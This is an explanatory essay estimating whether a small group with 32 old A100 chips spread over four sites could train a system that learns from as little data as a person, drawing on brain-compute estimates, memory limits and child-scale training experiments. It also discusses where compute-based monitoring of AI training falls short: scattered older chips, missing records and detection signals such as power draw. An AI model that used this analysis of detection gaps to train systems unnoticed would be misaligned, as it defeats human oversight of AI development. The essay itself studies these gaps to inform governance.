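# Could a small group reach human-level learning on a few old chips, and would anyone notice?

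## What is being asked, and the measures needed to answer it

The AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, and their makers train them on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A person learns a language, arithmetic and a trade from a tiny fraction of that material, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Nobody has yet shown software that can learn as much from so little data and power. If somebody did, large data centres might no longer be needed, and a few people with a few dozen older chips might train a system that learns as people do.

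This matters for supervising the most capable AI, because many plans for doing so depend on training being large-scale. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for verifying compliance with rules on AI training. The scheme relies on the fact that large training runs need many specialised chips and so leave "a large physical and logistical footprint". Shavit acknowledged that it does not cover small-scale training.

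The worry bundles together four questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. Does human-level learning fit in a small amount of computing at all?
2. Would a small group find the method?
3. Would the training run on old chips scattered over several places?
4. Who would notice?

The fourth question matters little unless the answer to each of the first three is yes. The questions are also related, because a method that needs very little computing is easier to run on scattered chips and harder to spot.

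### How a model learns, and what that costs

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word). In training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated billions or trillions of times. Running the model afterwards means using the finished parameters to make predictions without changing them.

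The large laboratories train in two stages. The first, pretraining, is the guessing game on a huge body of text. This stage is usually measured by pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as how well the raw model compresses the information in text. A lower loss is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding or science problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to success.

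The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts an amount, as kilometres do, and FLOP/s is a speed. The total that a task uses up is its compute. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations go into making the guess and four into working out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. *How to Train Your Robot*, from the newsletter Construction Physics, puts its training text at about 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 3.15e23 FLOP (1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Running a model takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token because it skips the correction.

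A chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its speed. Accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chip, limits the size of model it can hold. Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A finished model usually takes up two bytes per parameter, whereas a common training set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction, and running averages that steady the corrections.

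### Learning like a person and scoring like one

From here on, human-level learning means picking up new skills and knowledge from about as much experience as a person needs. The term describes data efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data. This differs from scoring like a person on a test, which current systems can do on some tests despite being far less data-efficient than people.

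OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. The index combines results from many tests into one number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the basic recipe as training "on a very large corpus of data". He doesn't say how large Astra's corpus was, but Construction Physics puts the training data of today's biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens.

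A person who heard or read 50,000 words a day, a generous estimate, would have met about 365 million words by the age of 20, or nearly 500 million tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 20,000 times as much. This ratio is a fair measure of the gap in text, but a poor measure of the gap in experience, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and trying things out.

A model's test scores can also change while its ability to predict text stays about the same. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports an example from figures that Anthropic released in December 2026. In those figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Large-scale reinforcement learning can produce this pattern. It makes models more useful, but a higher score achieved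 this way is not evidence that a model needs less experience than its predecessor did.

The distinction is not sharp. As Pachocki points out, GPT-3 could already pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks a lot like quick human learning. But the model can do this only after pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, and what it picks up doesn't change its parameters, so it is lost once the examples are gone. A defender of the models could reply that a baby doesn't start from nothing either, since evolution supplied the brain's design. People disagree about how much that inheritance is worth. But a small group starting from scratch would have to supply everything the system learned along the way, so all of that learning has to be counted here.

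### The reference cluster

"A few old chips" is too vague to calculate with, so the example from here on is a cluster of 32 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 design, each with 80 GB of memory. The cluster runs for a year and is split across four places, with eight chips in each. Each group of eight is called a node, and the nodes work together over a network.

Its yearly compute takes three steps.

- One A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Thirty-two of them reach about 1e16 FLOP/s.
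- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. With 40% utilisation, a common planning assumption, the useful speed is about 4e15 FLOP/s.
- A year has 31.5 million seconds, which gives about 1.3e23 FLOP.

The 40% is the least certain of these numbers, particularly for chips in four different places. The year yields about 6e22 FLOP at 20% and about 1.6e23 at 50%, but a difference of that size doesn't affect anything below. Analysts often express computing speed in Nvidia H100 chips, the generation after the A100. One A100 is about 0.3 of an H100, so the cluster comes to about 10 H100-equivalents. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's overview, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

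Memory sets a separate limit. Each node has 640 GB, and when nodes work alone for long stretches, each must hold a complete copy of the model in training. At 16 bytes per parameter, that allows at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because intermediate results also need memory. A model of 20 billion parameters would fit comfortably. By the formula above, the cluster could train it on about a trillion tokens in its year, and the finished model would run on a single A100.

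For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1e25 FLOP, based on what is known about the hardware and the length of the run. The largest published estimate for any training run is about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, in Epoch AI's overview.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Years on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15e23 | 2.5 |
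| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | about 170 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5e26 | about 4,000 |

Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. That is one every day or so, compared with 170 years for a single run on the small group's chips.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 figure low-precision. When developers reveal too little about a training run, Epoch AI estimates the compute from test scores, and this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is public. The Grok 4 figure rests largely on statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Even if the Grok 4 figure is off by a factor of two, the cluster would still need between 2,000 and 8,000 years.

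Even less is public about the closed models of 2026. No estimate for GPT-6 Astra comparable to those in the table has come to light, and laboratories generally keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms as well as to more computing. His statement is the company's own claim, and it gives an upper limit for most of its 2026 models but no figure for any single one.

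Readers immediately disagreed about how bad this news was. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3e26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series and now revised downwards, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. He also argued that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov seems right on both points, though his revision is a reason to be cautious about outside guesses. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take the reference cluster about 800 years, which is much less than 4,000 but still hopeless with today's methods.

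The company Magic claims to have better methods already. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and train further), on about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The reference cluster could supply that much compute in about 15 months. Magic measured the result itself, by how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the claim holds up, it would show that a model can reach a given quality of prediction with much less compute, but not whether the model learned from less text.

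"Training compute" normally means the compute used in the final run only, as Epoch AI stresses in its analysis of GPT-5, and leaves out the experiments that came before. A group with 32 chips has to do its experiments and its final run on the same chips, so 1.3e23 FLOP is the most it could put into the final run in a year, and it would almost certainly use less.

With a human-sized body of text, however, the cluster is not obviously too small. A person meets 500 million tokens in 20 years, and the cluster can train the 20-billion-parameter model on all of them in about four hours, or some 2,000 times in a year. Today's methods gain little from that much repetition, so they can't make much use of the spare compute. We lack a method that learns more from each word by using more computing on it, and the 4,000-fold gap to Grok 4 is very little help in estimating how much computing such a method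 would need.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The first question is whether human-level learning fits on the cluster, and the brain is the only working example. Multiplying estimates of the brain's speed in FLOP/s by the number of seconds from birth to age 20 gives its lifetime compute, which can be compared with the cluster's 1.3e23 FLOP. The comparison can show whether the cluster is in the right range, but it doesn't provide a method, and estimates of brain speed differ by factors of a thousand or more. Experiments using about as much data as a child receives are more relevant because they measure data efficiency directly. They show how well published methods perform, but a disappointing result doesn't limit what untried methods could achieve. Trends in algorithmic progress measure the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed ability. They help estimate how quickly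 a year of computing on the cluster becomes more valuable, though the fixed ability is usually a test score or a level of text prediction.

Whether a small group would reach human-level learning first is mostly a matter of argument, because nobody can run the experiment and the history of the field has examples that support both sides. By debating the question, experts can at least identify which assumptions matter most, such as whether finding the method takes thousands of large experiments or one good idea.

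The third question has the firmest evidence. Several groups have publicly trained models over the internet, using chips in different places, and it is clear whether each run produced a working model. However, those runs used ordinary methods that need a lot of data, and an unknown method might require nodes to exchange more or less information.

Two kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone would notice. Tests of signals such as power draw or network traffic can measure how often a detector catches a run and how often it raises a false alarm, under conditions the testers chose. Tracing chips, purchases and people depends on records, which may not exist for older hardware. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his monitoring scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate them. Such a scheme could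 reliably catch only runs too large for those chips to carry out. Counting known cases doesn't solve the problem, because the count leaves out runs that nobody noticed.

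## Estimates of computing power and memory drawn from the brain

Brains don't compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), so it is hard to estimate from them how much computing human-level learning takes. An adult human brain has roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which signal to one another with short electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Experience changes the strength of synapses, which is a large part of how a brain learns.

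Expressing a brain's speed in FLOP/s means deciding how much arithmetic would do the same job. Most later writers start from Joseph Carlsmith's attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who notes that his own training is in philosophy, wrote it after consulting more than 30 experts. It was written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

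Carlsmith wanted a computing speed that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do what the steel does, but the smallest number that would be enough could be much lower.

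### Counting spikes

The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the brain's signals. Its core is one multiplication:

FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

He assumes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each receiving a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spike arrivals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival. One FLOP covers a simple model in which the spike adds the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron, and the rest is a margin for complications. The result is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

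A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The upper figure is enough for a model that tracks the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary.

Carlsmith thinks learning fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and so need less frequent updating. But he names learning as a significant source of uncertainty, which matters here because the question is how much computing it takes to learn. The brain also signals in other ways, such as with chemicals that spread through the tissue and electric fields between neighbouring cells. He expects these to add little to the total, because they are mostly slower, less precise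 or rarer than spikes.

The true figure could lie outside the range. A very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, from Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020, could imply 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, so a more efficient design might need less than 1e13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more convincing, and noted that it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

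### Three cross-checks

One way to check the range is to take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up the computing power the machine needs. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is often used. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his estimate implies 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain. More recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so this method does little to narrow the range.

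Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes input from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need 1e10 FLOP/s to match that rate. To scale this up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the classifier would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses were 1% and 100 times, which give 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the brain, and his full range runs from 1e13 to 3e17. He calls these inputs "very made-up", but it takes rather extreme guesses to get far above 1e17.

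Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic on 8-bit numbers could reach about 1e21 FLOP/s, or about 1e19 with the multiplying circuits that chips use now. The limit is not strict, because a brain need not do anything resembling ordinary arithmetic, and in theory a computer can do almost any calculation with very few erasures. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about it still expected the real requirement to be far lower.

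The last check compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain does no better at this than a V100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the A100, which would suggest 1e14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and arrived at 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported both estimates without vetting them.

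In Carlsmith's judgment, 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He also warns that the experts willing to talk to him about such a question may lean towards low answers, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on it.

### A lower estimate

In January 2023 Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, reviewed the same multiplication and lowered nearly every factor. He preferred 1e14 synapses. He traced the figure of 1e15 to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded several quantities up and treated every neuron as if it had as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. He thought 0.1 spikes per second was more realistic than one, and saw no need to allow more than one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse. These changes give an estimate of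 at most 1e14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes then argued that even this estimate is too high, because it counts the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, a programmer who understood how the brain learns would write that method directly for the chip. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 for this reason, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He keeps 1e14 as an upper limit, which he considers very conservative.

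This is about the speed of an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, which performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and 85% that one on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or better. He counted a system as human-level only if it could do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both probabilities are conditional on somebody having found the method and people having spent a few years making it efficient, and they apply to running the system, not training it.

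The lower synapse count and firing rate are corrections of fact, and they have persuaded at least one critic. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, agrees that 1e14 arrivals per second is the better estimate, but he rejects the step from arrivals to FLOP. Graphics chips reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, densely filled tables of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, since each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so a table of its connections is mostly zeros and most of the chip's multiplications involve zeros. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell puts the brain's 1e14 sparse operations at perhaps 1e16 FLOP/s on such a chip, and in his direct reply to Byrnes he went as high as 1e17.

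Byrnes answered that a program would not need a separate table entry for each synapse. A few lines of code could replace a bundle of 100 neurons that together perform one function. This is plausible, but impossible to check until somebody knows what the function is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate of 108 forecasters at the time was 3e17 FLOP/s for a system on a par with humans, about 3,000 times his limit, though Byrnes found only one forecaster who gave a specific argument for a number that high.

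### Twenty years of learning on 32 chips

Multiplying each estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP per second by the 6.3e8 seconds in twenty years gives a figure for lifetime compute. Dividing that figure by the cluster's 1.3e23 FLOP a year gives the number of years the cluster would need to do the same amount of computation.

| Brain's speed in FLOP/s | Where the figure comes from | Lifetime compute in FLOP | Time on the reference cluster |
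|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 6.3e21 | 18 days |
| 1e14 | Byrnes's upper limit | 6.3e22 | 6 months |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 6.3e23 | 5 years |
| 1e17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 6.3e25 | 500 years |

Whether a lifetime of learning fits on 32 old chips depends on which estimate is used. All four estimates in the table are respectable, and the answer ranges from "easily" to "not remotely". In the middle of the range the cluster falls short, but a group could make up the difference by paying for more chips. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the cluster would need five years, while 160 A100s would need one.

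If the brain's speed is anywhere in Carlsmith's range, a company has already used more computing on a single model than a person's brain does while growing up. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain's total over that period is only twice the compute used for GPT-3, and GPT-4 used about 33 times as much as the brain. Even at 1e17 FLOP/s, the estimate for Grok 4 is eight times the brain's total.

Byrnes noted that, by the same calculation, raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million for AI systems built like today's language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. He mentions, but only partly believes, the suggestion that a learner as large as the brain would keep benefiting from more experience for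 millions of years, far longer than people live. The ratio matters a great deal for a small group because at 20, anyone who can run such a system can also train one if they are patient, while at hundreds of millions only very large organizations can.

The table also doesn't show how fast the cluster must learn. To get through 20 years of experience in six months, it has to process experience 40 times as fast as a person does. One A100, at the 40% utilisation assumed for the cluster, does about 1.2e14 FLOP/s, which is enough to run a brain at Byrnes's estimate only slightly faster than real time. The rest of the speedup has to come from dividing the work among chips. Each chip could run part of one brain, or each could process a different stretch of experience and share what it learns with the others.

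For the first arrangement, Byrnes imagined a brain cut into 400 cubes, one per chip, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He estimated that only about a thousandth of the signals would need to pass between chips, because most of the brain's connections are short. That is encouraging for chips in one room, but a thousandth of 1e13 or 1e14 signals per second is still a lot to send between four places. Pooling separate experiences would need much less traffic, but people can't do it, so we have no evidence from the brain about how well it would work.

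### Memory

Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and fast enough access to it, and he says his figures don't show which actual machines would suffice. Memory therefore needs its own estimate, and estimates of memory vary even more than estimates of speed.

Counting synapses gives a high estimate of the brain's memory. At one byte each, 1e14 synapses need 100,000 GB, about 40 times the cluster's 2,560 GB. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that measures the world's computing in units of human brains, uses 1e15 bytes, or a million GB.

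In 2023, Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of learned information, far less than its number of synapses might suggest. He estimated that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge that language models also hold, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 would probably compress to 100 GB, and he guessed that it holds 100 times as much of this material as any person does. That puts about 1 GB in a tenth of the cortex and about 10 GB in all of it. As a check, permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 GB, and he thought that rate was, if anything, too high. A total of 10 GB is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He explains this low figure by noting that synapses also do the brain's calculating, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

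In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. He raised his limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised at least 9,000 books more or less word for word. The plain text alone would come to about 3 GB, and Peek also memorised material that is harder to compress, such as phone books.

Byrnes's other correction matters more here. He wrote that he had been sloppy about the difference between the useful information a brain holds and the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of an enormous number of weakly supported hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them gradually builds up. It can discard most of them once learning is over. This would explain a familiar finding in machine learning, that training a large model and then shrinking it works better than training a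 small one. Byrnes left his probabilities for the gaming PC unchanged, partly because he expects the weakly supported hypotheses to come into play less than 1% of the time. But a group that wants to train a system from scratch needs to know the capacity required during learning, and 100 GB is not an estimate of that.

Cannell had argued this from the start. He accepts that the brain's information might compress to something small, but objects that a compact store is slow to use because each query involves processing most of it, whereas the relevant part of a large, sparse store can be found quickly. He argues that you can save memory or computing, but not both. He estimates the brain's capacity at 10 TB (10,000 GB), and has argued that training a human-level system would take something like 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory required, regardless of the speed estimates.

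The next table converts each figure into a number of 80 GB A100s. The training column multiplies by eight, as for today's models, though an unknown method might need a different multiple.

| Estimate | Size in GB | A100s to hold the finished system | A100s to train it | Fits in the cluster's 2,560 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Byrnes, corrected in 2024 | 100 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
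| Cannell | 10,000 | 125 | 1,000 | No |
| One byte per synapse | 100,000 | 1,250 | 10,000 | No |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1,000,000 | 12,500 | 100,000 | No |

The same calculation converts Cannell's 10 TB into 1,000 chips, which matches his own number, although he may have reached it differently. Even with the corrected Byrnes figure, memory is tighter than it looks, because training at that size would take 800 GB and each node has 640 GB. The system would fit in the whole cluster but not at any one of the four sites, so the nodes could not each keep a complete copy and work alone for long stretches.

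The speed of reading from memory is a further limit. If each spike arriving at a synapse requires reading one byte, the brain's 1e14 arrivals per second require 1e14 bytes per second. An A100 reads about 2e12 bytes per second, and 32 of them read about 6.4e13, so the cluster would take about 31 years to process 20 years of experience, instead of the six months in the earlier table. Language models mostly avoid this limit in training because they process many pieces of text at once and use each number fetched from memory for all of them. A system that learned from one continuous stream of experience would not have this advantage.

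The argument about gigabytes rests on a disagreement about why people learn from so little data. Cannell thinks size is a large part of the reason, because a larger model does more computing on each example and learns more from it. Brains can add synapses more easily than they can get more experience, so evolution produced a huge system that learns from little data. Companies using graphics chips have plenty of text but limited memory, so they built smaller models and trained them on far more data. If he is right, a small group can't match human data efficiency with a small memory, because that efficiency depends on having a large one.

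Byrnes thinks the explanation lies mainly in the learning method, and he used a rough calculation to argue that the brain's many synapses don't reduce the computation it needs. A forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3e11 FLOP. If the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it performs 3e12 FLOP during a 0.3-second thought. The brain therefore uses about ten times as much computation as GPT-3, when it should use less if synapses saved computation. Cannell redid the calculation and found the two about equal, given how uncertain the inputs are, though the brain had learned from perhaps a hundredth of the text. That result favours Cannell on the amount of experience needed, which is the relevant measure here. It doesn't show that size is the cause, since brains and language models differ in many other ways.

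### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his work to forecast when AI would transform the economy, which she defined roughly as raising world growth from 3% a year to 30%. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates the training compute required from several biological reference points, or "anchors". For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, the 32 years or so that an intelligent person needs to reach peak productivity, and got 1e24 FLOP. The reference cluster could do that much computation in about eight years.

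She didn't think 1e24 would be enough, so she raised the middle of her estimate by a factor of 1,000, to 1e27. That would take the cluster nearly 8,000 years. She called the factor "somewhat arbitrary" but had three reasons for choosing a large one. First, models in 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets. She estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had practiced for 10,000 lifetimes. Second, human technology tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as its counterpart in nature. Third, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, the structure of language or how objects behave.

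Even with the extra factor, Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor and gave it 5% of the weight in her forecast. Epoch AI's summary adds that all her anchors together got 90%, with the other 10% reserved for the possibility that they were all far too low. Her main doubt was that the lifetime anchor made the cost of success look too low. AlphaStar had taken about 1e23 FLOP in 2019, and rich companies could easily have paid for ten or a hundred times as much. If that much computation were enough to transform the economy, she would have expected someone to have done it already.

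Byrnes replied that nobody had done it because nobody knew how. He assumes that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that is really different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand but haven't yet discovered. If so, most of Cotra's reasons are much weaker. Rich companies can't buy a method that nobody has discovered. The amount of data current models need is little evidence of what a different kind of algorithm would need, and one that works like the brain should need about as much experience as the brain does.

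He also accused her of counting the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's work on a computer. On the hardware figures Byrnes used, that would draw 200 kW, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human technology is generally worse than nature's would count that gap again. He guessed that the factor should be well below one after a few years of improvements. Some neural circuits, for instance, only send a wave of activity round and round. Simulating one might take 30 neurons and all their connections, while a programmer could do the same job in one line with a sine function. He thought it plausible (a probability above 25%) that training from scratch would end up costing less than $10 million.

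Byrnes's replies are good if his assumptions hold, and his point about double counting is right about energy even if they don't. But the replies depend mostly on those assumptions. Cotra was asking what it would take with methods descended from those of 2020, whereas Byrnes assumed a method that removes the difficulty.

Grok 4 provides a limited test of her version. Its training run used an estimated 5e26 FLOP, half of her 1e27. If the lifetime anchor held for ordinary methods, a run of that size had close to an even chance of producing transformative AI, and a better chance given improvements in method since 2020. World economic growth has not risen tenfold. But new technology takes years to spread through an economy, so this is weak evidence against her version, and it has no bearing on Byrnes's.

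### Did evolution do most of the training?

A much stronger version of the objection in Cotra's remark about babies is that lifetime compute leaves out most of the training. On this view, evolution did that training over hundreds of millions of years, and a child's 20 years of learning only refine the result.

Cotra also estimated how much computation evolution used. Nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds. She assumed that about 1e21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with roughly the brainpower of a tiny worm and doing 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying these figures gives 1e41 FLOP, which would take the reference cluster almost 1e18 years. A small group could not reach human-level learning if it had to repeat evolution's search.

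The small size of the genome weakens the objection. The human genome fits in about 750 MB, less than a tenth of even Byrnes's low figure for what one adult has learned, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. So evolution can't have passed on a large body of knowledge, though it could have passed on a wiring plan, some settings and a set of good learning rules. Those may be very hard to find even if they are short. Byrnes thinks this is largely what evolution did, and that a small team of programmers could find the equivalent by trial and error.

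Cotra was sceptical that a computer could search directly for something the size of a genome. Such a model would have very few parameters and do millions of operations with each, which is unlike anything researchers know how to train. She also considered a smaller case, a system with about as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, trained to pick up new video games as quickly as people do. Training it would have taken 2.7e23 FLOP, or two years on the reference cluster, and cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Several groups had tried to train systems that learn how to learn, but none had produced this one. She took that as substantial evidence that the search is harder than the size of the genome suggests.

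The objection applies mostly to the computing needed to find a method. A group that already had one would only have to simulate the lifetime, while a group still looking would also have to run every failed attempt on the same 32 chips. If it could judge a design after two simulated years of childhood, each trial would take 18 days at a requirement of 1e14 FLOP/s, and the cluster could test 20 designs a year. At 1e15 FLOP/s, it could test two. Byrnes expects that one or two full-length runs would be enough, along with "lots and lots of smaller-scale studies", but a cluster of this size would struggle to run those smaller studies.

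### Newer work, and the missing method

Neuroscience has advanced considerably since 2020, but these ranges have not narrowed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* favors 1e16, within a range of 1e15 to 1e17, and says the question has "no canonical answer". Neither reports a new measurement of how much arithmetic it takes to match a synapse.

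*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent survey. Brain emulation means reproducing a brain's inner workings on a computer, which is more demanding than achieving human-level learning. A single graphics chip can now simulate an entire insect's nervous system, and large clusters have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, though with very simplified neurons. For mammal brains, the survey finds that memory capacity and the links between chips have replaced raw speed as the main hardware limits. This supports Cannell's view of the problem, at least for copying the brain neuron by neuron. A group that followed Byrnes and rewrote the brain's method to suit the chip might avoid both limits.

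The choice between 1e13 and 1e17 depends on which biological details a faithful copy of the brain needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this unresolved in their survey. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species, so there is little data to check a simplified model against.

Ample computing power has not been enough to fully simulate the worm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Cotra's estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, one A100 could run about ten billion of them. But Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations, and by 2025 the best models reproduced only specific behaviours. Better recordings would help, but might not be enough. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad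 Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes information.

Estimates from the brain therefore suggest that a small group's chips might be enough for human-level learning, but they don't help the group find the method it would need. Using more chips hasn't produced such a method either. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took about as much compute as 800 people's brains use from birth to age 20, yet the largest models still train on vastly more text than a person reads or hears.

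## Experiments in learning from as little data as a child gets

Researchers can measure data efficiency without knowing how fast the brain computes, by training a model on about as many words as a child hears and testing what it has learned. Many groups have done this since 2023, mostly with models small enough for a university budget. Others fix the amount of text and use far more computing than usual, to see how much more a model can learn from the same words.

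The usual limit on training data, 100 million words, comes from estimates of how much speech children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) starts from 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech the child overhears. That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. The earlier figure of 50,000 words a day is several times higher because it includes reading and is a generous estimate.

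A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and even ten trillion is about 75,000 times as much. The count for children is rough, and the amount of speech addressed to them varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures, but even with an error of that size, the models would still train on several thousand times as much language as a child gets.

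### The BabyLM challenge

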